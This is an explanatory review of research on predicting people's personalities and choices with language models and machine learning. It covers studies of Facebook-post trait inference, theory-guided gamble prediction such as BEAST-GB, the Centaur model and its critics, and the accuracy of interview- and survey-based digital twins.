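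In the study of Facebook posts, the two language models agreed with each other far more than with the users. When the researchers combined the ratings from both years, the correlations between the models ranged from 0.58 for neuroticism to 0.83 for extraversion. Both models may have detected something real about how people behave online that the users' questionnaires didn't measure. They may also have shared assumptions about, for example, what an outgoing person posts. The questionnaire had only two questions per trait, so the correlations with self-reports are probably too low. Even so, agreement between judges is evidence of accuracy only if the judges could have made different mistakes. The same applies to the finding by Youyou and colleagues that computer models agreed with one another more than human judges did.

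*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, November 2026) shows how a language model can look accurate without using the information it was given about a person. The researchers gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 myPersonality users and asked each model to complete a 60-item questionnaire as each user would. They converted the answers into trait scores from 1 to 5 and measured how far these were from the user's actual scores. They also ran the models without any posts, and compared both sets of results with scores drawn at random from a large population survey.

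For openness, GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.50 points when it answered one question at a time, compared with 0.68 for the random draws. This gap isn't enough to show that its predictions were tailored to each person, because two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, were off by only 0.47 when they had read nothing by the person. The users in this sample were unusually open, with a median score of 4.25, so a model that gives everyone high scores will usually be close.

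GPT-4's average error was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest actual openness scores and 0.4 for the middle half, but 1.1 for the lowest quarter. It was least accurate about the people who differed most from the rest of the sample, for whom a personal prediction would have been most useful.

Random draws are also an easy benchmark to beat. If scores follow a bell curve, drawing them at random produces an average error about 40% larger than giving everyone the population average, so a model can beat the draws just by predicting scores close to that average. Di Cursi and colleagues included the population average as a secondary benchmark, but they didn't report correlations, which would show how well the model ranked people. A model that gives everyone similar scores might still rank them fairly well.

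The posts reduced Llama's error for agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68 when it answered the whole questionnaire at once, and GPT-4 also showed signs of using them to judge agreeableness. But the benefit was inconsistent, and adding more text didn't reliably reduce the error. Even when the researchers supplied the person's actual trait scores instead of posts, models other than GPT-4 often gave answers close to average for people with unusually high or low scores. GPT-4 gave suitable answers for extraversion and neuroticism.

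The researchers acknowledge that newer models may do better than GPT-4 and the three small models, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. Their comparison is still useful for any model. To find out whether a prediction reflects an individual, researchers should check how much worse it becomes when they remove all the information about her.

### Claims to read motives from language

Some companies sell software that they say can detect what motivates customers or job applicants from how they write or speak. These claims get little support from the personality studies, which compare inferred traits, rather than motives, with questionnaire scores. Two applicants with identical scores for conscientiousness may want the same job, one for the salary and the other for the short commute.

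If a customer writes that she is closing her bank account because of a new fee, software can record that stated reason. This may be useful, but her explanation can be mistaken or merely polite. A company that claims to find unstated motives would need to show that its software passes the "what if" test. For example, if the bank removed the fee, customers whose departure the software attributed to it should be more likely to stay than the others.

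Group averages also do little to justify judging a particular applicant. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) infers personality-style profiles from people's conversations with chatbots, but warns against using them to make claims about any individual's actual personality. An employer who rejects someone because of such a profile is making that kind of claim, and usually can't find out later if it was wrong.

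## Whether a theory of how people decide improves prediction of new choices

A bank would have to drop its fee to find out whether software had correctly identified its customers' motives. Researchers who study gambling choices can test predictions more cheaply, because they can invent as many new choices as they like and pay people to make them. They have used such experiments to compare predictors with a built-in theory of decision-making to predictors that learn everything from data.

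These theories describe how people in general weigh gains, losses and risks. They do not explain why a particular woman wants the money, and many of the experiments predict what share of a group will choose an option, not what one person will do. They therefore bear on the question about reasons only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close in one respect, because the theories combine how much someone values each outcome with how likely she thinks it is, much as a reason-based predictor combines wants and beliefs. If that structure helps predict unfamiliar gambles, a similar one might help predict who will eat cultured meat.

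### Ten thousand gambles

Suppose someone can have $8 for certain or a 50% chance of $20. The simplest theory is that people choose the higher average payout, which here is the gamble's $10. Expected utility theory allows each extra dollar to matter less than the one before. If a woman values x dollars at √x, the gamble is worth 0.5 × √20, or about 2.2, and the certain $8 is worth about 2.8, so she takes the $8. Prospect theory also allows people to treat probabilities subjectively, for example by giving a 1% chance more weight than it deserves. It values a gamble with payoffs xᵢ and probabilities pᵢ as:

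V = the sum of u(xᵢ) × w(pᵢ)

Here u is how much a payoff matters to the person and w is how much weight she gives its probability.

For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected people's choices between pairs of gambles in 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They trained neural networks, programs that can learn almost any relationship from examples. Some networks had to follow one of the theories and could learn only the best curves for u and w. Another received the payoffs and probabilities of both gambles and could combine them in any way. The researchers tested each network on problems it hadn't been trained on and counted how often it correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose.

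| What the predictor assumes | Correct about the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility theory, with u learned from data | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, with u and w learned from data | 82.3% |
| No theory | 84.8% |
| A mixture of theories | 84.2% |

The network without a theory did best only because it had so much data. When Peterson and colleagues limited the data to the scale of earlier experiments, theories that people had devised tended to predict choices better than the networks did. The modern version of prospect theory, which economists generally prefer, predicted better than the earlier version on small datasets but slightly worse on large ones. Peterson and colleagues suggest that theories of choice may have stayed simple because researchers lacked the data to support complicated ones.

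The unrestricted network had learned that the value people put on a gamble depends on what else is on offer, which the simpler theories exclude. The researchers used this to build the mixture of theories in the table. It has two curves for u and two for w, and learns which to apply to each pair of gambles. In one of the curves for u, losses count for more than equal gains, as prospect theory had long assumed. The mixture was about as accurate as the unrestricted network but needed less data, and people can read its curves. When the researchers adjusted the mixture to each participant, its average squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory.

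Enke, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) found much the same in two-player games, where each player's payoff depends on what the other does. They analysed over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games. A neural network predicted the decisions better than the leading theories, and the researchers then modified it into a model that people can interpret.

However, the test problems in Peterson and colleagues' study came from the same broad range as the training problems. After training on thousands of gambles, the predictor faced more pairs of a familiar kind, much like the barista's next weekday afternoon, rather than a change in circumstances like the student's move to a different university.

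### Giving a theory to a learning program

A program that learns from data can also use a theory's forecasts as one of its inputs. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition that tested this approach. The organisers published people's choices in 210 problems, and teams predicted how often people would choose each option in 60 new ones. In some problems, the people choosing didn't know the probabilities and had to learn from the results of earlier choices.

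The organisers provided a model called BEAST (best estimate and sampling tools) as a benchmark. It assumes that people favour the higher average payout but also try to avoid discovering that the other option would have paid more. Suppose one option pays $10 for certain, while the other has a 90% chance of paying $11 and a 10% chance of losing $9. The second option pays only $9 on average, but people who choose it will usually be glad they did, because it usually pays more than the first. BEAST accounts for this attraction, which a forecast based only on average payouts would miss.

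The competition measured success by the "equivalent number of observations", roughly how many people a researcher would have to watch before their average choice predicted the next person's behaviour better than the model did.

| Entry | Rank out of 20 | Equivalent observations |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, with BEAST's forecasts and assumptions as inputs | 1 | 23.7 |
| Best behavioural model without machine learning | 2 | 22.7 |
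| Only entry that used no behavioural theory | 16 | 15.2 |

The difference between the top two entries was not statistically significant. The winner's forecasts also correlated at 0.963 with BEAST's, so machine learning had made only modest corrections to the theory.

A bad theory can be worse than none. Plonsky and colleagues compared several theories on the problems in which participants knew the odds and had received no feedback. BEAST scored 15.2 and the best version of prospect theory scored 7.2, although BEAST had an advantage because it was fitted to additional problems. The priority heuristic, a theory that people compare gambles on one feature at a time, scored 0.57, so observing one person's choices would have been more informative. Every theory became more useful when a learning program could use its forecasts and correct them.

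In the final version of the paper, published under the same title, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) call the winning model BEAST-GB. GB stands for gradient boosting, a method that adds small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. On two large datasets, BEAST-GB predicted choices more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. This qualifies Peterson and colleagues' finding that BEAST on its own fell behind their best network as the data grew, because a theory that predicts less accurately by itself can still improve a program that uses it.

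BEAST-GB also predicted choices well in experimental settings it hadn't encountered, and did better there than direct empirical generalisation, which uses the choices people made in one setting as the forecast for another. One plausible explanation is that any set of recorded choices partly reflects who happened to take part and the details of how the researchers ran the experiment. Using those choices as a forecast carries these effects into the new setting, while a model based partly on theory is less likely to reproduce them.

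### New people or new gambles

A forecaster may have to predict the choices of different people or choices among different options. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) separated these two tasks using data from 44 groups of participants in 14 earlier papers. The participants had stated the guaranteed sum they considered as good as a gamble, for instance $4 in place of a 50% chance of $10.

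The researchers compared expected utility theory and prospect theory with two "black boxes", flexible methods that use no economic theory. One was a random forest, which Breiman had graded F for interpretability. When they fitted and tested each method on the same group, the black boxes had smaller errors than the theories in 38 of the 44 groups. Prospect theory's errors were on average only 6% larger than the forest's.

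They then fitted each method to one group and tested it on another. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so a large error needn't mean that a method has transferred badly. To allow for this, Andrews and colleagues calculated:

normalised transfer error = the method's error in the new group ÷ the smallest error any of the methods achieves when fitted to the new group

A value of 1 means nothing was lost by learning from a different group. 90% of the values lay between 1.02 and 2.62 for prospect theory, and between 1.02 and 6.42 for the random forest. Both methods transferred almost perfectly in the easiest cases, but the forest did much worse in the hardest ones. A third measure compared each method's error in the new group with its error after refitting to that group. Refitting helped the black boxes far more, so people who use them benefit more from data from the new group.

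The black boxes predicted less well mainly because the gambles were new to them, rather than because the people were. Thirty of the groups came from a single study across different countries, and nearly all of these had evaluated the same 27 gambles. When Andrews and colleagues looked only at those groups, the theories lost almost all of their advantage.

In the researchers' example, a predictor is given only the fact that people consider $3 as good as a 50% chance of $10. It must then predict what sure amount they would consider as good as a gamble that pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise. A decision tree trained on that one answer predicts $3 again, although the gamble pays at least $10. Expected utility theory can fit the first answer by assuming that people value x dollars at about x^0.58. The new gamble is then worth 0.1 × 20^0.58 + 0.9 × 10^0.58, or about 3.99, which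 is the value of roughly $10.87. People's actual answer in the example is $11.

This is good evidence that a theory can help with unfamiliar options, but the black boxes were fairly simple and were trained on only one group at a time. When Andrews and colleagues trained every method on three groups, the gap narrowed. A program trained on many different experiments might not need the theory.

### Centaur

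Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a program of this kind, called Centaur, to predict behaviour in any psychology experiment that someone can describe in words. They first assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. The experiments cover gambling, memory, learning and other subjects. The researchers rewrote all of them as text, so that each transcript contains a participant's instructions, the events of the task and the participant's choices.

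They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, by training it further on specialised data. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original total. They trained the new parameters only to make the participants' actual responses more probable, not to predict the rest of the text. Nobody wrote a theory of decision-making into Centaur, but Llama had presumably learned a good deal from its original training text about why people do things.

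Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the remaining 10%. For each choice, the model saw the participant's earlier choices and gave a probability to every possible response. The researchers then averaged the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual response. Centaur scored 0.44, where lower is better, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.44, or 64%, for what the person did. The table converts their other scores in the same way. The "specialised model" is one that psychologists had designed for that task.

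| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| New number of options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. The researchers then tested it on a task with a new cover story. Psych-101 includes a version of this learning task about spaceships looking for treasure on other planets, and the new version used magic carpets. In the next test, people chose repeatedly among three options with uncertain rewards, whereas Psych-101 has similar tasks with two options or with more than three. The specialised model barely improved on the 33% that an even guess would give. So having a theory didn't guarantee that a model would transfer, even to a closely related task.

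The reasoning test used questions based on the American law school admission test, and Binz and colleagues had deliberately excluded logical reasoning from the training data. Fine-tuning still helped, but the forecasts were weak. An even guess would have given each answer a 20% probability if the questions had that test's standard five answers. Centaur performed well on six other types of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

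Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur with its own responses fed back to it in place of human choices. In a task with two options and uncertain rewards, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and chose the less familiar option about as often as they did. Musslick (2025) argues that a reliable simulator of participants would be as important for the behavioural sciences as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, has been for chemistry.

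### Predicting without the instructions

Centaur's critics accept that it predicts well, but doubt that it does so by working out what the task requires. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), by researchers at Zhejiang University, describes what happened when they removed the information that a participant would need. They used the four tasks on which Centaur had performed best, and changed the transcripts in three ways:

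- They deleted the instructions but kept the description of what happened during the task.
- They deleted everything except the sequence of choices, such as which key the participant pressed each time.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to choose the key J every time.

Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed, and when they were replaced with an instruction to keep choosing J. Given only the sequence of choices, it beat them on two of the four. The Zhejiang researchers concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. For example, some people tend to repeat their last response and others to alternate, and a model can detect these habits without understanding what the responses mean.

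Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, similarly found that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in the order of people's choices. Centaur beat the specialised models when Xie and Zhu gave it no task at all, but it did worse than those models on other tasks when they removed the participant's earlier choices.

The order to choose J is weaker evidence than it seems, because Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what participants would do, not to obey instructions. The transcripts still showed people pressing other keys, so a sensible human forecaster would also have concluded that they were ignoring the order. The results with no instructions or no context are harder to dismiss. But Centaur's predictions became significantly worse in every altered condition on every task, so it had been using some of what the critics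 removed. The simulations that used only Centaur's own choices also count against the idea that it merely continues a person's pattern, although it had trained on those types of task.

The cover-story test is also inconclusive. The carpet task has the same underlying structure as the spaceship task, so habits such as repeating a choice that was just rewarded could help to predict behaviour in both. A better test would change one instruction in a way that makes participants behave differently, and check whether Centaur's predictions change to match. For example, researchers could tell half the participants that the rewards no longer count towards their pay. If those people stop looking for the best option, a model that uses the instructions should predict this before it is given any of their choices.

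Other critics object to what Binz and colleagues infer from accurate predictions. *Centaur: A model without a theory* praises Psych-101 as a resource but questions Centaur's contribution to a theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises concerns about treating matching behaviour as a sign that the model and the mind work in similar ways. Both objections are versions of Block's argument that it matters how a system produces its answers. Binz and colleagues partly anticipated this, since they say that a model that predicts behaviour is only a first step towards a theory.

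In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. Binz and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5 on a measure where lower scores are better.

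The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings, apparently because a more reliable expert had liked it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, which improved the score to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's. The new rule can be stated in one sentence. The researchers had to find the explanation themselves, but they used Centaur's predictions to learn that the first rule was incomplete and to identify which choices to examine.

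Researchers have continued to develop such models, including smaller ones in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), and have tried using Centaur as a basis for digital twins. Making the models smaller or more accurate would not resolve the critics' objections unless the models also passed tests like the one with the changed instruction.

### What a theory of choice leaves out

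These experiments support part of the argument that predicting choices requires understanding reasons when conditions change. A good theory is most useful when data are scarce or the options are unfamiliar, and it adds little when different people are choosing among the same options. Broad enough data can partly substitute for a theory, as Centaur's results with three options suggest. In Plonsky and colleagues' study, the best predictor of choices between gambles combined theory with data.

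For the canteen manager, cultured meat is a new option for the same diners, which is the kind of change that Andrews and colleagues found hardest for the black boxes. A theory of how people weigh outcomes would give her a way to combine how much a diner cares about sparing animals with how likely the diner thinks cultured meat is to spare them. But she couldn't learn from the theory which of the 100 people who never order meat care about animals.

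Researchers who study gambles rarely face this problem, because they can assume that everyone prefers more money. They need to learn only how strongly people want it and how people treat risk, which a few numbers can often describe. The diners want different things, so the manager would have to find out what each of them wants before the theory could predict anyone's lunch.

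## Whether more personal detail makes simulated individuals more accurate

The canteen manager could find out what her diners want by talking to each of them at length, but she would still have to turn the conversations into predictions. Digital twins are one way to do this. Researchers put a record of a person, such as an interview transcript or answers to hundreds of survey questions, into a language model's prompt, then ask the model to answer a new question as that person would. They usually don't train the model on the person's data, so it relies on the record and on what it has already learned about people in general.

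Simulated individuals allow a fairly simple test of whether knowing a person's reasons helps to predict her choices. A list of demographic facts, such as age, sex and political party, includes correlates of her choices but almost nothing about why she makes them. A long interview also contains her beliefs, aims and values. If these help to predict choices, a simulation given the interview should be more accurate than one given the list. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, the computer scientist Joon Sung Park compares a simulation given the interview to a good friend or a therapist who can predict a person's answers.

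An interview may fail to improve accuracy because it left out what mattered or because the model used it badly. If it does improve accuracy, the gain may come from the extra facts in it rather than from an understanding of the person's reasons.

### A two-hour interview

Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The script, taken from another research project, began by asking for their life story and ended by asking what they hoped for and valued most. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, filled in a Big Five personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

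The researchers gave the model Claude Opus 5.5 five different records of each participant. When a record included survey answers, they removed the answer the twin had to predict, and for personality they removed every answer about the same trait. One column of the table shows the share of survey questions the twins answered exactly as the person did. The other two columns show average errors, on a scale from 1 to 5 for personality and from 0 to 1 for the games, so lower is better.

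| What the prediction uses | Survey answers correct | Personality error | Game error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample's commonest or average answer | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Ideology, party, race, gender and age | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
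| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

On the survey, predictions from demographic facts were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer for everyone. Accuracy was nine points higher with the interview than with demographic facts. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%, so about 24 minutes of conversation kept three-quarters of the gain. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7% accuracy, which suggests that what people said mattered much more than how they said it.

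*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) quotes older figures from this project. Relative to people's own consistency, accuracy was 0.83 with interviews and 0.74 with demographic facts, and 0.66 with interviews on the economic games. In the newest version, Park and colleagues report 0.83 with interviews and 0.71 with demographic facts for the older model GPT-4o, and 0.88 and 0.77 for Claude Opus 5.5. The newer model was more accurate with either source, but the advantage of interviews stayed at about nine percentage points of raw accuracy. On the games, the relative score for interviews is now 0.48, down from 0.66.

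The games matter because they were the part of the study in which people's answers affected their earnings. In one, a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. Across the games, personal detail didn't reduce the error, and no twin was clearly more accurate than predicting the average choice for everyone. The interview helped slightly with ranking people. Within each game, the interview twins' choices correlated with the participants' at 0.11 on average, compared with 0.04 for the demographic twins. Participants' own choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.44.

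Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour when money is at stake. That would fit the example of the students who expected to buy daffodils for charity and didn't. The interviews may also have had little to do with the games. When Claude read the transcripts, it found a basis for inferring how a person would play in only 5.5% of cases.

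Three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, but they designed the study and collected the data before founding it.

### Five hundred answers

Peng and colleagues ran the largest test of digital twins on new questions. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who had each answered over 500 questions in about two and a half hours. The questions include 14 on demographics, 279 on personality and 85 on cognitive ability, as well as others on economic preferences, prices and well-known biases in judgment.

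The researchers invited these people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part in at least one. The researchers had registered their plans and 164 outcomes in advance. These included how willing people were to share a particular article, how likely they were to apply for a particular job, and what they thought of employers using algorithms to choose staff. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions, acting as each participant's twin. Accuracy here means how close the twin's answer was to the participant's on the answer scale, and the correlation is calculated across people for a single question.

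| What the twin was given | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers drawn at random, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 or more answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The difference between 0.746 and 0.748 is not statistically significant, and it would hardly matter if it were. On a seven-point scale, both twins would miss by about a point and a half. Even the model that knew nothing about the person would miss by only 1.6 points. (Its correlation isn't zero because some participants saw different versions of the questions, and its answers varied with the version.)

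The additional answers improved the correlation, but from a very low level. If the answers follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.197 means the twins correctly identify which of two people will give the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with about 55% using demographic facts alone.

In the earlier example, two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. The full twins answered 3 and 5, and the demographic twins answered 3 for both, so every answer was off by one point. The full twins' answers were both too high, so subtracting one point from each would make them correct. Shifting the demographic twins' answers by the same amount could not correct both, because they would still be identical while the two people differ.

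Peng and colleagues based the example on a real outcome from the study, lack of control. With full data instead of demographic facts, the correlation for this outcome rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. A forecaster who could check a few of the twins' answers against real ones might therefore find the twins more useful than the accuracy scores suggest.

The 500 answers may not have contained the information needed. The researchers gave the same data to XGBoost, which uses gradient boosting, as BEAST-GB did. Unlike the twins, XGBoost also learned from other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Even when it learned from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins ranked people about as well as XGBoost did when it learned from 180 people. So GPT-4.1 seems to have extracted a fair amount of the information in the answers that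 helps rank people, and neither method could extract much more. Personality tests and puzzles may be of little use in predicting whether someone will share a particular article, or people's answers to such questions may depend partly on chance.

### Stereotypes and sensible choices

Peng and colleagues also found that the twins varied less than the people they represented on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a full twin's answers differed by an average of 0.252 from the person's, but by just 0.132 from those of a twin given only the person's demographic facts. The researchers concluded that the twins were stereotyping, relying on demographic facts and making little use of the other information about each person.

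This comparison suggests a problem but exaggerates it, because people are inconsistent and two twins run on the same model share its tendencies. The earlier results that Peng and colleagues quote for Twin-2K-500 imply that people's first and second answers to the same questions were about 0.18 apart, though those questions were different from the ones used here. At that distance, even a perfect record of someone's first answers would have been further from her second answers than the two twins were from each other.

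Park and colleagues repeated the stereotyping test on their own data. Twins made from people's self-written paragraphs agreed with a demographic prediction 15.6 percentage points more often than they agreed with the person. Twins given the interview and survey answers agreed with the person 3.6 points more often than with the demographic prediction. Stereotyping is therefore avoidable, at least on survey questions that resemble the information the twin was given.

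The twins also showed a distortion that Peng and colleagues call hyper-rationality. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly when their human counterparts didn't, and their choices showed better quantitative judgment. They also failed to reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse version of one option makes people more likely to choose that option. The twins didn't favor the default option in a newly designed experiment, but they strongly favored it in a famous published experiment on defaults, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of that experiment.

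This is a problem for predicting choices from reasons, because the obvious method is to work out what would best serve a person's aims. An employee's twin may compare several pension plans and choose the one that suits her goals, while the employee herself never opens the letter about them. In Park and colleagues' games, the twins' average choices were also closer than people's to the ones that would earn the most, and interviews didn't correct this.

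Twins can also exaggerate how strongly people react to a change. Park and colleagues ran five experiments that each varied one feature of a situation, such as whether someone had caused harm on purpose. Demographic twins overstated the effects by a median factor of 8.2. Using interviews and survey answers together reduced this to 4.9, which is still far too high for planning policy.

Changing the model did not solve these problems for Peng and colleagues. Their best overall result came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero, which gave an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. They also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several versions of Gemini, a GPT-4.1 that they had trained further on the Twin-2K-500 data, and Centaur, which did worse than GPT-4.1 despite its training on psychology experiments. All these models are behind the best of late 2026. But Park and colleagues' comparison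 of GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that a newer model may improve demographic and detailed twins by similar amounts, so the benefit of adding detail would stay the same.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Personal detail raised survey accuracy by up to 12 points in Park and colleagues' study, but made almost no difference in Peng and colleagues' mega-study. Some of the apparent conflict comes from how the two studies measured success. Most of Park and colleagues' correlations are across several traits or games within one person's answers, which is an easier test than the mega-study's correlation across people.

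Park and colleagues' supplementary results include both kinds. For interview twins, the correlation for personality was 0.83 within a person and 0.56 across people. For the games it was 0.48 within a person and only 0.11 across people. The personality figure of 0.56 is still far higher than the mega-study's 0.197, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation. (It also happens to match what Youyou and colleagues achieved with Facebook Likes, although their model had learned from other people's questionnaire scores and the twins hadn't.)

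The interview and the survey also covered many of the same topics, such as political views and family background. Some of the survey answers may therefore have been in the interview transcripts, as Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*. Park and colleagues had removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated an interview question. Keeping them would have raised the interview twins' accuracy from 69.4% to 72.4%.

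Even with duplicates removed, the interview transcripts still contain some of the answers. For 200 participants, Claude judged that the answers to 10.5% of the remaining questions were directly stated in the transcript, and that 41.4% were either stated or implied. On questions whose answers were neither stated nor clearly implied, the interview twins still did about five points better than the demographic twins, so the overlap explains only part of their advantage.

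A language model's familiarity with the questions probably also affects its accuracy. The General Social Survey has existed for decades, so the model's training data presumably includes a lot about which answers go together. Many of the mega-study's questions were new, and some were about materials the researchers had just created.

Kinzinger and Hartmann's study helps separate these explanations. Like Peng and colleagues, they used a correlation across people, but they tested twins on questions from the same survey that supplied the twins' data. That survey, the German Socio-Economic Panel, has run for 41 years and covers subjects such as work, family and household equipment. The researchers built twins of 500 participants with three openly available models, gave the twins increasing amounts of data, and tested them on 183 held-back questions.

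Accuracy and correlation both rose with each addition of data, though the last quarter added relatively little. The best accuracy was 0.788, and the best correlation was 0.590, three times the mega-study's correlation. The studies differ in other ways, but the choice of measure can't explain this gap because both figures are correlations. A more likely explanation is that most questions in a long general survey are closely related to others in the same survey. For instance, someone's hours of work are a good guide to her other answers about her job.

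The studies suggest that personal detail helps when it is closely related to what the forecaster wants to predict. In the canteen, too, records of plant-based burger sales would have helped to predict who would eat cultured meat, while diners' scores on 26 personality scales might not have.

### Interviews about windows and doors

Deng and colleagues tested interviews on material that the participants hadn't discussed. They interviewed American homeowners about buying windows and doors and about a particular brand. They randomly assigned 154 people to answer fixed questions aloud and 139 to talk to an AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions. Everyone then rated two of the brand's postal advertisements and two of its commercials, and ranked two sets of three marketing claims.

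Twins given the full record were somewhat more accurate than twins given demographic facts. In the group with fixed questions, the full record raised accuracy on the ratings from 0.726 to 0.742 and the share of pairs of claims they ordered correctly from 63% to 67%. The full record also included questionnaires on topics such as how much people care about prices, so the interview may not account for all of the improvement.

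With follow-up questions, participants spoke for an average of 8.1 minutes instead of 4.3, and 24 interviews revealed about 112 different customer needs, compared with 76 from 24 interviews with fixed questions. But the twins built from the longer interviews were no better at predicting ratings or rankings. A company could therefore learn more about why its customers buy windows without getting better at predicting which advertisement each of them will like.

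Participants had also explained their reactions, so the researchers could compare each person's reasons with those their twin gave. A language model rated the similarity from 0 to 4. Twins whose reasons were more similar to the person's made more accurate predictions. Accuracy was linked more strongly to this similarity than to how much of the person's explanation could have come from the interview.

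This could mean that getting the reasons right improves prediction, but a correct guess can also make the reasons match, because the twin produced its explanation to go with its answer. If a woman and her twin both rank a claim about the warranty first, both will probably talk about the warranty, whatever led the twin to that ranking.

In another part of the study, the researchers gave each twin the person's real reasons. They first added her response to a similar item, such as her ratings and comments on the other commercial. In a separate test, they also added her explanation of the response the twin had to predict.

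| What the twin was given | Accuracy on ratings | Pairs of claims in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Interview and other data | 0.743 | 67% |
| The same, plus her response to a similar item | 0.787 | 69% |
| The same, plus her explanation of the response to predict | 0.815 | 81% |

The large improvement in the rankings may have come from the explanations giving away most of the answer, rather than from the reasons they contained. Participants had to say why they preferred their top claim to the others, which usually reveals their top choice. A forecaster who knew only the top claim and guessed the order of the other two would get 83% of the pairs right on average, and the twins did slightly worse than that.

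The ratings are better evidence of how much reasons can help with prediction. Even with the person's own explanation, the twins missed by about 0.74 points on a five-point scale. This is understandable, because someone who says she liked the photographs but found the offer confusing could have given a 3 or a 4. Davidson's doubt about conflicting reasons applies here, since the explanation lists her considerations without showing how much each one counted. Her response to a similar advertisement did help, perhaps because it gives some idea of how generously she rates.

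Deng and colleagues also found that the twins' explanations were more analytical than the participants', especially for the postal advertisements. Participants more often reacted to what they had just seen, while the twins tended to draw on circumstances the person had described in the interview. A man's careful account of replacing his patio doors won't help his twin much in predicting that he will dislike a commercial because of its music.

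### What the interview supplied

An interview contains facts about a person's life as well as their reasons, and a language model can use either. One of Park and colleagues' participants mentioned being on disability for about 17 years, from which the model could infer that this person had no supervisor at work, without any insight into their aims. Another participant distrusted banks because of how they had been behaving and preferred credit unions. This distrust is a reason for choosing where to keep money, but it also nearly answers the survey's question about confidence in banks.

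The results suggest that much of the interviews' benefit came from the facts they contained. The transcripts gave or implied the answers to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but only about a quarter of those about political, social and moral attitudes. Interview twins did better than survey twins on topics such as people's background and work, but worse on attitudes. If the interviews had helped mainly by revealing what people believe and value, we would expect interview twins to do better on attitudes.

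A program without any explicit account of reasons can also predict answers about as well as the best of these twins. Park and colleagues trained decision trees on participants' survey answers, personality answers and demographic facts. The trees predicted 72.6% of the survey answers correctly, compared with 72.8% for the twins that had the interview and survey answers. But to predict the answer to each question, the trees needed about 840 other people's answers to it, while the twins needed none. This gives twins the advantage of being able to attempt questions nobody has answered yet, although the mega-study found them weakest on such questions.

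When the researchers converted each interview transcript into a list of numbers for the trees, accuracy was 61.6%, about the same as with demographic facts alone. Compressing two hours of talk this way loses a lot of information, which put the trees at a disadvantage. Still, the twins were 69.4% accurate with the same transcripts, which means that they were interpreting what people said in a way that the simpler method couldn't. Using someone's reasons requires this kind of interpretation, but the disability example shows that using other information can require it too.

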